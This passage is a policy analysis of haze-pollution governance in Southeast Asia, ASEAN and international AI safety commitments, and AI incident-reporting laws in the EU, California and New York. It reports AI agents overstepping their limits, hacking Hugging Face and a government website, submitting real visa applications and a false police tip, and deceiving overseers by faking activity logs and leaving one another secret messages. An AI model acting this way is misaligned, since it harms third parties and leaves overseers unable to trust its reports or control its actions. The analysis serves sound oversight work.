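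For a fair comparison, researchers would measure fires with the same instrument throughout and compare years with similar rainfall. They would also account for changes in the land, since newly drained peat burns more easily than wet peat. To credit a particular policy with an improvement, they would need data from similar places the policy did not cover and from at least one severe drought after it began.

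*Declining severe fire activity on managed lands in Equatorial Asia* (Sloan, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) meets several of these conditions. It groups daily satellite detections from 2002 to 2019 into separate fires and scores each by how long it lasted and how much heat it gave off. After controlling for rainfall, the paper finds that the rate of severe fires in Indonesia fell by 19 to 27 per cent, but it finds no significant trend without that control.

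This is the best evidence that something improved, but total fire did not fall significantly even after adjusting for rainfall, and peat swamp forest made up a growing share of severe fires. Since peat causes most of the haze, a fall in severe fires on farmland may bring Singapore less relief than one would expect from the percentages.

Less encouragingly, Koplitz and colleagues estimated that the 2015 haze killed more than twice as many people as the 2006 haze. The weather in the two years was similar, though the 2015 drought was the most severe since 1997. Fires in Sumatra and Kalimantan gave off only about 9 per cent more heat in 2015 than in 2006, but in Sumatra the share of fire heat from peatland rose from 44 to 72 per cent, and the share from timber concessions rose from 27 to 55 per cent. The treaty had by then been in force for almost twelve years, and it had not kept fire off peatland,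 which produces the most smoke.

Mongabay's *As fires ravaged Indonesia in 2023, some positive trends emerged, data show* (2024) reported that far less land burned in 2023 than in 2019 under similar conditions, which suggested that fire prevention might be working. Any progress was still too small to protect the region in the severe drought of 2026. The 2026 fires don't rule out earlier progress, because a very strong El Niño could cause terrible fires even if prevention had improved.

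### The treaty's effect and Indonesia's own measures

Nobody seems to have estimated how much the treaty itself affected the fires. Doing so would be difficult because all ten of ASEAN's members at the time joined, leaving no similar states outside the treaty for comparison.

The timing suggests the effect was small. Sloan and colleagues found a decline that began long before Indonesia joined the agreement. Indonesia's largest reforms followed the 2015 fires, which did enormous damage at home, so it had good reason to adopt them without a treaty. *Indonesia Has Ratified the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution* warned that ratification would not guarantee an end to the haze without better coordination and law enforcement within Indonesia.

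If pressure from neighbouring countries reduced burning, it should have fallen most where the smoke reaches those countries. The severity of fire seasons fell by 16 per cent in Sumatra, the large Indonesian island nearest Singapore, and only moderately elsewhere. This is consistent with an effect of foreign pressure, but farmers and companies also converted Sumatra's peatland first, so they probably had less left to clear and more crops to protect from fire.

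The evidence for Indonesia's own measures is more direct. After 2015 the government and plantation companies concentrated on villages with a history of fires, using patrols, firefighting teams and rewards for villages that did not burn. Sloan and colleagues report that such programmes kept fires below expected levels across 11 million hectares of farmland. In the 627 communities involved, fire activity from 2016 to 2019 averaged about 23 per cent of the level expected from earlier years. It rose to 70 per cent in the dry year of 2019, so prevention still helped in a drought, but much less than in wet years. Global Forest Watch's *After Record-Breaking Fires, Can Indonesia’s New Policies Turn Down the Heat?* likewise credited the new measures and favourable weather for a good start in 2016.

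Indonesia suspended new conversion of peatland in 2011, though later studies cast doubt on whether this reduced deforestation or fires. In 2016 it set up an agency to restore 2.49 million hectares of damaged peat by blocking drainage canals.

Kiely and colleagues estimated what that restoration could have achieved by 2015. Too little restored peat existed to measure, so they used national parks in Kalimantan instead. The burned area would have been only 6 per cent smaller, but the fires would have given off 24 per cent less fine particulate matter and killed about 12,000 fewer people. Restoration would have saved 8.4 billion dollars between 2004 and 2015 and cost 3.2 to 7 billion. These results are promising, but they come from a model, and real restored peat may burn more readily than a national park.

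In June 2026 the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, a think tank, warned of severe haze because of El Niño, demand for biofuel and Indonesian budget cuts, according to CNA's *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026 amid El Nino* (2026). Demand for biofuel makes new oil palm more profitable, and budget cuts can leave fewer people to patrol in the dry season. The warning came before the worst fires, but a correct forecast does not show how much each cause contributed. Researchers could better estimate the effect of the budget cuts by comparing districts that had the same drought but lost different amounts of funding.

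### Why the regime did not achieve more

Perth USAsia Centre's *Southeast Asia’s great haze* blames non-interference for a "toothless" treaty that gives Indonesia little incentive to change. The treaty lacks penalties, but adding them would not have been enough without enforcement. Indonesia has its own laws against burning, and Koplitz and colleagues note that many of the accused escape with minimal punishment. Singapore has had fines since 2014 but has convicted nobody. Eco-Business' *This year’s haze is set to cost Singapore more than 2015’s* (2026) reports that neither Singapore nor Malaysia has managed to make polluters pay.

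Non-interference explains why neighbours could not do more, because it let Indonesia withhold concession maps and refuse firefighters. When Malaysia again offered help in October 2026, an Indonesian minister replied that the country was "still capable of handling the situation ourselves". But Indonesians suffered more than nine in ten of the estimated deaths in 2015. Non-interference can't explain why Indonesia failed to protect its own people, so any good explanation has to start with causes inside the country.

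Ties between plantation companies and officials are part of the haze problem. The Perth USAsia Centre points to the political influence of the palm oil sector, which produces 4.5 per cent of Indonesia's GDP. An official who depends on a company's support has little reason to inspect its land. But the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, and palm oil companies are not the whole problem. Sloan and colleagues cite research that found a significant link between oil palm concessions and fires in 2002 but not in 2015, after allowing for rainfall and vegetation. Heat data from Sumatra in 2015 point to timber land far more than oil palm, although they do not show who lit the fires.

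Weak central control over local government explains more of the pattern. District governments gained wide powers over land after 1999, including the power to issue many plantation permits, while ministers in Jakarta made the promises to ASEAN. Koplitz and colleagues point out that in many places traditional community rules and national law both govern burning and can contradict each other. Farms lie beside or inside large concessions, and people sometimes light fires to reclaim disputed land. Even an honest inspector may struggle to establish who broke which rule.

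Burning is also cheap for the person who does it. Kiely and colleagues estimate that using fire instead of machinery saved landholders at most 1.2 billion dollars over the six largest fire events between 2004 and 2015. The fires caused 93.9 billion dollars in losses, mostly to other people. Many small farmers have no access to machinery, so a ban leaves them with no affordable way to clear land.

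The local explanations also fit the period after 2015 best. Fires in the targeted villages fell well below expected levels, although the treaty had gained no penalties and ASEAN had not relaxed non-interference. Indonesia had put more effort into prevention, and President Joko Widodo had threatened to dismiss local police and military commanders who let fires spread. Penalties and foreign pressure may still matter if they make a government keep up that effort in wet years, when the danger seems remote.

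### Which parts have evidence of benefit

The evidence is strongest for fire prevention in Indonesian villages, because researchers compared the actual number of fires with the number they expected. The evidence for rewetting peat is the next strongest. Rewetting has a sound physical basis and good results in models, but it has been tested only in small field trials.

Regional monitoring clearly produces useful information, but there is no comparable evidence that it reduced burning. ASEAN credits the treaty with laying the groundwork for a regional peatland task force, which helps governments carry out a shared strategy. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has shown how much peat the task force has kept wet.

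The regime has spent very little on what seems to work. The treaty's fund had collected US$350,000 by 2015, while Singapore alone lost S$2.32 billion to the 2026 haze. Quah and Or suggest that affected countries help pay for alternatives to burning, which would be worthwhile if it cost less than the damage it prevented. Charging the victims may seem unfair, and companies might leave prevention to foreign taxpayers, so Quah and Or would still hold companies responsible and would release the money in stages as the risk of fire fell.

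## Voluntary AI safety commitments

ASEAN's members have a treaty on haze but none on AI safety. They and the largest AI developers have instead made promises that no court or authority enforces. Such a promise can still help a state that foreign AI might harm if it is specific enough to be broken, outsiders can check whether it is kept, and breaking it has consequences for whoever made it.

### ASEAN's two guides

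ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, described it as a baseline standard for the region (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The guide is mainly for organisations that design or use AI, and it closely follows a framework that Singapore wrote for its own companies. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and gives practical advice on running an AI project.

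The guide's advice on human oversight is typical. A company estimates how likely its system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. If both are high, a person should approve each decision. If both are low, the system can run by itself, and in between a person should watch and be able to take over. This is sensible for a bank that uses AI to assess loans. But the company also chooses the safeguard, and nobody outside the company checks the estimate or the choice. The guide also offers a government nothing when a company in another country harms its citizens.

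The first guide left out generative AI, so ASEAN added a supplement in 2025. The supplement covers risks such as false answers, deepfakes, fraud and leaks of confidential information, and recommends outside testing and incident reporting. A roadmap for responsible AI followed the same year.

The supplement warned about deepfakes a year before the Grok scandal, but it gave governments no means of making xAI fix the problem. Indonesia and Malaysia therefore had to rely on their own powers to block the chatbot.

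### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The region's main new institution is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's members adopted a declaration to establish it (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards, in support of ASEAN's existing committees of digital officials. CADE's list of functions does not include testing models or investigating incidents, although the declaration recognises fraud and cross-border harm as risks.

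Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network after feasibility studies and consultations with the other members. Gonzalez reports in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* that the network's designers wanted every member to be able to take part, whatever its level of digital development.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the network to have a headquarters in Malaysia early the next year, with a secretariat and a council of senior officials to direct it (*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and agreed to base the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). In July, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year". The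 declaration had left ministers to work out funding, and ASEAN does not appear to have published a budget. By late 2026 the network had a mandate but had not published any work.

A delay of some months is minor compared with the haze centre's. The network is based on a leaders' declaration, so it doesn't have to wait for six parliaments or cabinets to ratify a treaty. But it may open on time with too little authority to do much and as little money as the haze treaty's fund.

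The network could do useful work without more authority, such as testing the leading models in Khmer, Lao and Burmese and publishing the results. American and Chinese developers have little commercial reason to test thoroughly in these languages, and most of the governments concerned have no institute that could do it.

### Binding laws in Southeast Asia

Vietnam was the first ASEAN member to pass a comprehensive AI law, which its National Assembly approved in December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels and places the heaviest duties on the highest level. Providers classify their own systems, but the authorities can check the classification. A high-risk system must pass an assessment before anyone uses it, and foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam.

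The contact point should spare Vietnam the trouble Singapore had serving notices under the Haze Act, but the law is too new to judge. Systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law is also aimed mainly at AI supplied or used in Vietnam, so it shares the EU AI Act's weakness against agents that escape from tests abroad.

Other members have passed narrower laws or are still drafting. In 2024 Singapore banned realistic digital fakes of candidates during elections, with fines of up to S$1 million for social media companies that ignore an order to remove them. It has otherwise preferred voluntary frameworks, including one for AI agents published in January 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had begun work on AI rules by 2025.

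Vietnam is much poorer than Singapore but legislated first, which weakens the argument that only rich countries can regulate AI. But a law costs less to write than to enforce, and Indonesia's bans on burning land show that a country can pass a law without enforcing it well.

### Declarations beyond ASEAN

Finland and Norway launched an international appeal on 21 September 2026, just before world leaders met at the United Nations. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems evaded testing safeguards and got into real-world systems without permission. It makes three requests:

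1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

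Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was the only ASEAN leader to sign the call at its launch. Neither the United States nor China signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The call stayed open to others, and *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (The Hague Insider, 2026) counted 21 countries the next day.

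The signatories did not promise to do anything by a particular date. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and most of the developers concerned are in countries that did not sign. They asked states only to explore the call's most ambitious idea, the international institution.

Earlier statements had wider support. In May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement in Seoul on severe AI risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and the United States among the signatories, but not China. The 2026 call was a different text with different sponsors, so the absence of Indonesia and the Philippines doesn't prove they have lost interest. The absence of the United States matters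 more because most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 came from American companies.

Seven weeks after the September call, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. This time no ASEAN state signed, not even Singapore. The companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

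The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains some promises that would matter to an affected state. Developers commit to having a way to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their tests. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. That would help countries with no testing institute, if the results covered risks those countries care about.

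The Paris text also recognises a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", but it commits nobody to pass them. The haze treaty, by comparison, has no rule on liability. The Paris text is just as loose on independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could easily read that as permission to carry on as before. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

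Some ASEAN governments are also looking to China. At the summit in November 2026, Malaysia called for closer ASEAN-China cooperation on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). Kao had made a similar case in Shanghai in July, and described China's own governance initiative as focused on sovereignty. That focus should appeal to states committed to non-interference, and China is home to several frontier developers. But the focus on sovereignty would be less helpful after an incident, when an affected state needed to ask what a Chinese regulator had known about a Chinese company.

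### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific company promises date from the same 2024 meeting in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* there, and four more joined later. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China, though not DeepSeek. Each company promised to:

- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025
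- define thresholds at which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable without further safeguards
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

By December 2025, the research group METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, but the count included none of the Chinese signatories. Some companies were late, including xAI, which published only a draft by the deadline and then missed its own deadline for the final version, which appeared in August 2025.

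That is a reasonable record for promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. The deadline probably helped, because anyone could see on the day which companies had missed it. Publishing a framework is easy, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows it when a product launch is at stake.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises. Companies had promised transparency, but the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

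Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a more serious test. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. The new version dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. It also separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. The company reasoned that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

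This is hard to reconcile with the last of the Seoul promises, at least as an ordinary reader would understand it. But a breach would be hard to prove, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. The consequence for Anthropic was mainly criticism, including the public statement against the change in November.

American companies have continued to make voluntary commitments. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported in September that leading AI and technology firms had signed a "morally binding" accord. The week before, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing, a case in which a legally binding commitment would have been more useful to Australia's government.

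| Promise | Most specific part | Who can check it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN's AI guides | Match human oversight to the risk of harm | The company that uses the AI | None |
| AI Safety Network | Open a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur in 2026 | Anyone | Some embarrassment for ASEAN |
| September 2026 call | Test models before release, with access for outside evaluators | Evaluators, if developers let them in | None for the states that signed |
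| Paris Declaration | Be able to shut down models, even in internal use | Mainly the developer | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Anyone, for publication; mainly the developer, for whether it obeys the framework | Bad publicity |

A law can add penalties for breaking a voluntary commitment without changing the commitment much. California did this in 2025 with a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and fines them up to $1 million per violation. The fines are small for these companies, but the law makes a public official responsible for deciding whether they have complied. The Seoul commitments probably made the law easier to pass, since companies could hardly object to publishing what they had already promised to publish.

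### The case for a binding ASEAN agreement

Anthropic's reversal is the best argument for binding rules in general, because a law that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone.

But an ASEAN treaty could not provide such a law, because most frontier developers are outside the region. Its value would have to come from what ASEAN members do control. They license data centres, decide which AI services may be sold in their markets, and police the scam centres. They can also require companies on their territory to keep records and hand them over.

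The scam centres are the clearest case for a binding duty, because they operate from ASEAN member states. A duty to investigate when another member sends evidence of fraud would apply to the governments that can raid the buildings, though those governments would probably resist it for the same reason.

ASEAN does sign binding digital agreements when its members expect to gain from them. On 14 November 2026 ministers signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Kao calls legally binding and region-wide. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) reports that it should enter into force in early 2027. *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the date as 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May. Either timeline is short compared with that of the haze centre.

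The agreement covers cooperation on AI, but its main purpose is to make digital trade easier. Letting data cross borders brings members business, so it is easier to promise than investigations of their own companies, which would bring them trouble. The agreement is therefore only moderate evidence that ASEAN would accept binding rules on AI safety.

The agreement may still be a good place for a few such rules. Because it is an economic agreement, members could use the Charter's "ASEAN Minus X" formula to go ahead without a reluctant government, if all members agreed to do so. Disputes over economic agreements also go by default to a panel procedure that the haze treaty lacks, although ASEAN's governments have avoided using it against one another. A duty to keep records of serious AI failures could plausibly count as a condition of digital trade, though it would be much harder to make that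 case for a duty to close scam centres.

### The case for voluntary rules

ASEAN's members differ widely in their capacity to evaluate AI. Singapore has an institute that tests AI models and belongs to the international network of such institutes. Laos and Timor-Leste have few specialists who could judge a developer's safety report, and those specialists have other duties. If a treaty required every member to evaluate frontier models, some would be in breach as soon as it took effect. A treaty with duties that every member could meet would require less of Singapore than it already does.

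Voluntary rules also change faster than treaties. ASEAN supplemented its 2024 guide within about a year, once it was clear that the guide should have covered generative AI. The haze centre's functions, by contrast, barely changed in 23 years. The science of peat smoke was fairly well understood in 2002, but nobody can predict with the same confidence what an AI agent will be able to do in 2030, so a detailed treaty could soon require precautions against the wrong things.

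Governments often promise more when the promise is not binding. The non-binding haze plan of 1997 had deadlines that the binding treaty left out. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised, among other things, not to build certain models, and they probably would not have accepted that as an enforceable duty.

Unequal capacity is a better argument for giving poorer states easier duties or more time than for keeping commitments voluntary. ASEAN already makes such allowances in trade, where Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had later deadlines for cutting tariffs. Every member could immediately name an official who must answer other governments' questions about AI, since this takes very few resources, and Singapore could do the testing and share the results. Lack of capacity also doesn't explain every failure. McPherson's report that scam syndicates exploit corruption suggests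 that some officials have reasons not to act, and a voluntary guide gives them no reason to change.

Timing is a better argument for keeping commitments voluntary, because ASEAN's governments have set other priorities for AI. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, worked on a declaration about AI for small businesses. Singapore's plans for 2027 emphasise wider use of AI, shared tools and easier data flows (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). If ministers tried to negotiate a full AI safety treaty now, they would probably spend years on it and end up with duties as vague as those in the haze agreement.

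ASEAN states could reasonably make a few procedures binding and leave the technical standards voluntary. A government can promise to name a contact, preserve evidence and reply by a fixed date without knowing what AI will look like in five years, and its neighbours can tell whether it has done so. Rules on how to test an AI agent or how much human oversight a system needs will keep changing, so they are better kept in guides that ASEAN can revise every year.

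## Duties to report AI incidents to national authorities

A government can warn its neighbours about an AI incident only if it knows about it, which with frontier AI usually means the developer has reported it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require such reports. These laws matter in Southeast Asia because they bind the American companies whose models people there use.

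### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

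A code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay", as the EU AI Act requires. A developer has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

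A separate EU rule requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the member state where they happened. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them, in most cases to December 2027.

California's law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

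1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A model contributes to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

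Developers normally have fifteen days to report such an incident, but only 24 hours if the public is in immediate danger, according to Brookings, an American think tank. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). New York allows only 72 hours to report one, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

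| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Same as California |
| Deadline | Two to fifteen days under the code | Fifteen days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
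| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU and California differ most in which harms trigger a report. If a model destroys ten million dollars' worth of property but hurts nobody, the developer would probably have to report it to the EU, but would have to report it to California only if the model had also deceived the developer in a dangerous way. California also requires reports of some kinds of deception before any harm occurs, which the EU's definition of a serious incident does not cover.

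Arnold and Llerena point out that Californian reports need little more than a date and a brief summary. The EU's code also asks for the chain of events, the victims, an analysis of the cause and any related pattern of near misses.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

The Hugging Face breach was the first serious test of these rules. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

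Nobody was injured and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, so only the fourth category, deception, could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against each of its conditions:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means they had, and it was not yet known whether they had hidden what they did.
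- **Outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** This was arguably met. OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, but it had not designed the test to make them attack a real company. KQED draws the same distinction.
- **Materially greater risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest to satisfy, because stolen test answers are a long way from mass injury.

The first condition now looks easier to meet. In late August METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Software that falsifies its own logs is deceiving its developer in any ordinary sense. The third condition is still debatable, so Snow's reading of the law is defensible. But finding the faked logs took weeks of investigation, and a company that has not investigated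 can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not require companies to have this kind of information before they report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

The Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data theft, but less convincing for what may be the first attack that unreleased AI models carried out by themselves. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

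OpenAI did notify the EU of the breach, though California had no right to be told. The breach may not have been a "serious incident" under the Act itself, since stolen credentials and code are not obviously serious harm to property. OpenAI probably reported it because it had signed the code of practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. A developer that hadn't signed could have made a fair case for not reporting the breach, so whether the EU is notified can depend on the wording of a voluntary code.

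Neither law produced a full independent investigation. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or it had handled the aftermath. Mission Local reports that they could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than Fortune gives, but that period still excluded irregular activity that OpenAI had detected in May. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

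California has been tightening its rules in other ways. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). On 18 November the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The reporting gap evidently remained that month, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks.

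### What GovAI would change

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found in work published on 18 September 2026 that existing rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from them.

The first is to require reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) already treated these as incidents, although there was no agreed definition of an AI incident at the time. An alarm at OpenAI on 27 June went unheeded, and the attack that METR and Redwood examined began about ten days later. If the alarm had counted as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have given a regulator a report by 30 June, in time to ask questions before the attack. A fifteen-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack. Even the shorter deadline would have helped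 only if the staff on call had recognised what the alarm meant.

GovAI's second recommendation is that reporting duties cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers are usually the first to use their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. For its hacking test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. SB 53 covers internal use, but its exception for tests designed to provoke deception leaves room for dispute each time about what a test was designed to do.

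The third is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's agreement on which dates and questions to cover.

GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. It recommends better attribution of agents, rules on preserving data, and a duty to draw up plans for fixing failures. Regulators would follow up, and the industry would share the lessons.

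Near misses and internal use are the most urgent of these, because without them an investigator would have few cases to examine and a safe harbour would have few to cover. They would also be the easiest to add to SB 53, by changing one definition. Arnold and Llerena would go further and let officials update that definition, since events that are surprising today may soon be routine.

### Visa applications and the federal demand

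The United States had no general federal law on reporting AI incidents when Anthropic contacted the State Department on 8 October 2026. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the practice page failed to load, so it found the real form and submitted that. It sent one application in May and nineteen in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been hacked.

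Anthropic had discovered the applications in late September, along with other incidents. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one of these, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model sent the tip in July, and the police, who criticised the delay, learned the truth in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident. Reporting deadlines generally start at discovery, so a strict deadline would have done little to shorten the delay. A duty to check test records regularly would have shortened it more.

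On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a newly created White House task force on advanced AI, declared that it was "not optional" for AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no indication of how the government would enforce this or what penalty a company would face for failing to disclose an incident.

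At its meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

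The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss must involve a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

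The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition. The visa applications probably do too, although no Californian rule would have covered them. The definition applies whether the agent was being trained, tested or used, and whether or not anybody outside the company was harmed. The agencies therefore adopted, in voluntary form, much of what GovAI wants the law to require.

The definition is less useful against the scams that cost Southeast Asians money. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it, so a scammer in Cambodia who asks a chatbot to write persuasive messages does not cause a control incident. The task force's broader demand might cover such misuse, but it is only a few sentences long.

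The federal effort could eventually replace state reporting. California's emergency office may accept a federal standard in place of its own, and members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports nationally and override some state rules. Until something like it passes, a company that ignores the task force does not appear to break any law, though it risks displeasing the administration, which may matter a good deal if it wants federal contracts.

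### Too many reports, lawsuits and leaks

Broader duties could bury officials in trivial reports. Agents constantly run into the limits of their tests, and if every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a small state office could not read every report. But serious cases are rare. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests found only three real break-ins, which any regulator could handle. For the rest, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine many events, with anything urgent reported in a quick notice and a fuller account later. The federal guidance calls for companies to score incidents by severity, which would help officials decide what to read first.

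Liability is a harder problem. A candid report lists what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies have good reason to worry, since two state attorneys general are already pursuing OpenAI over Hugging Face. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit will advise a company to report as little as the law allows.

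Aviation offers a well-tested way to protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can report theirs to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI safe harbour could similarly keep the report itself out of court while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a company can't gain protection by filing a misleading account.

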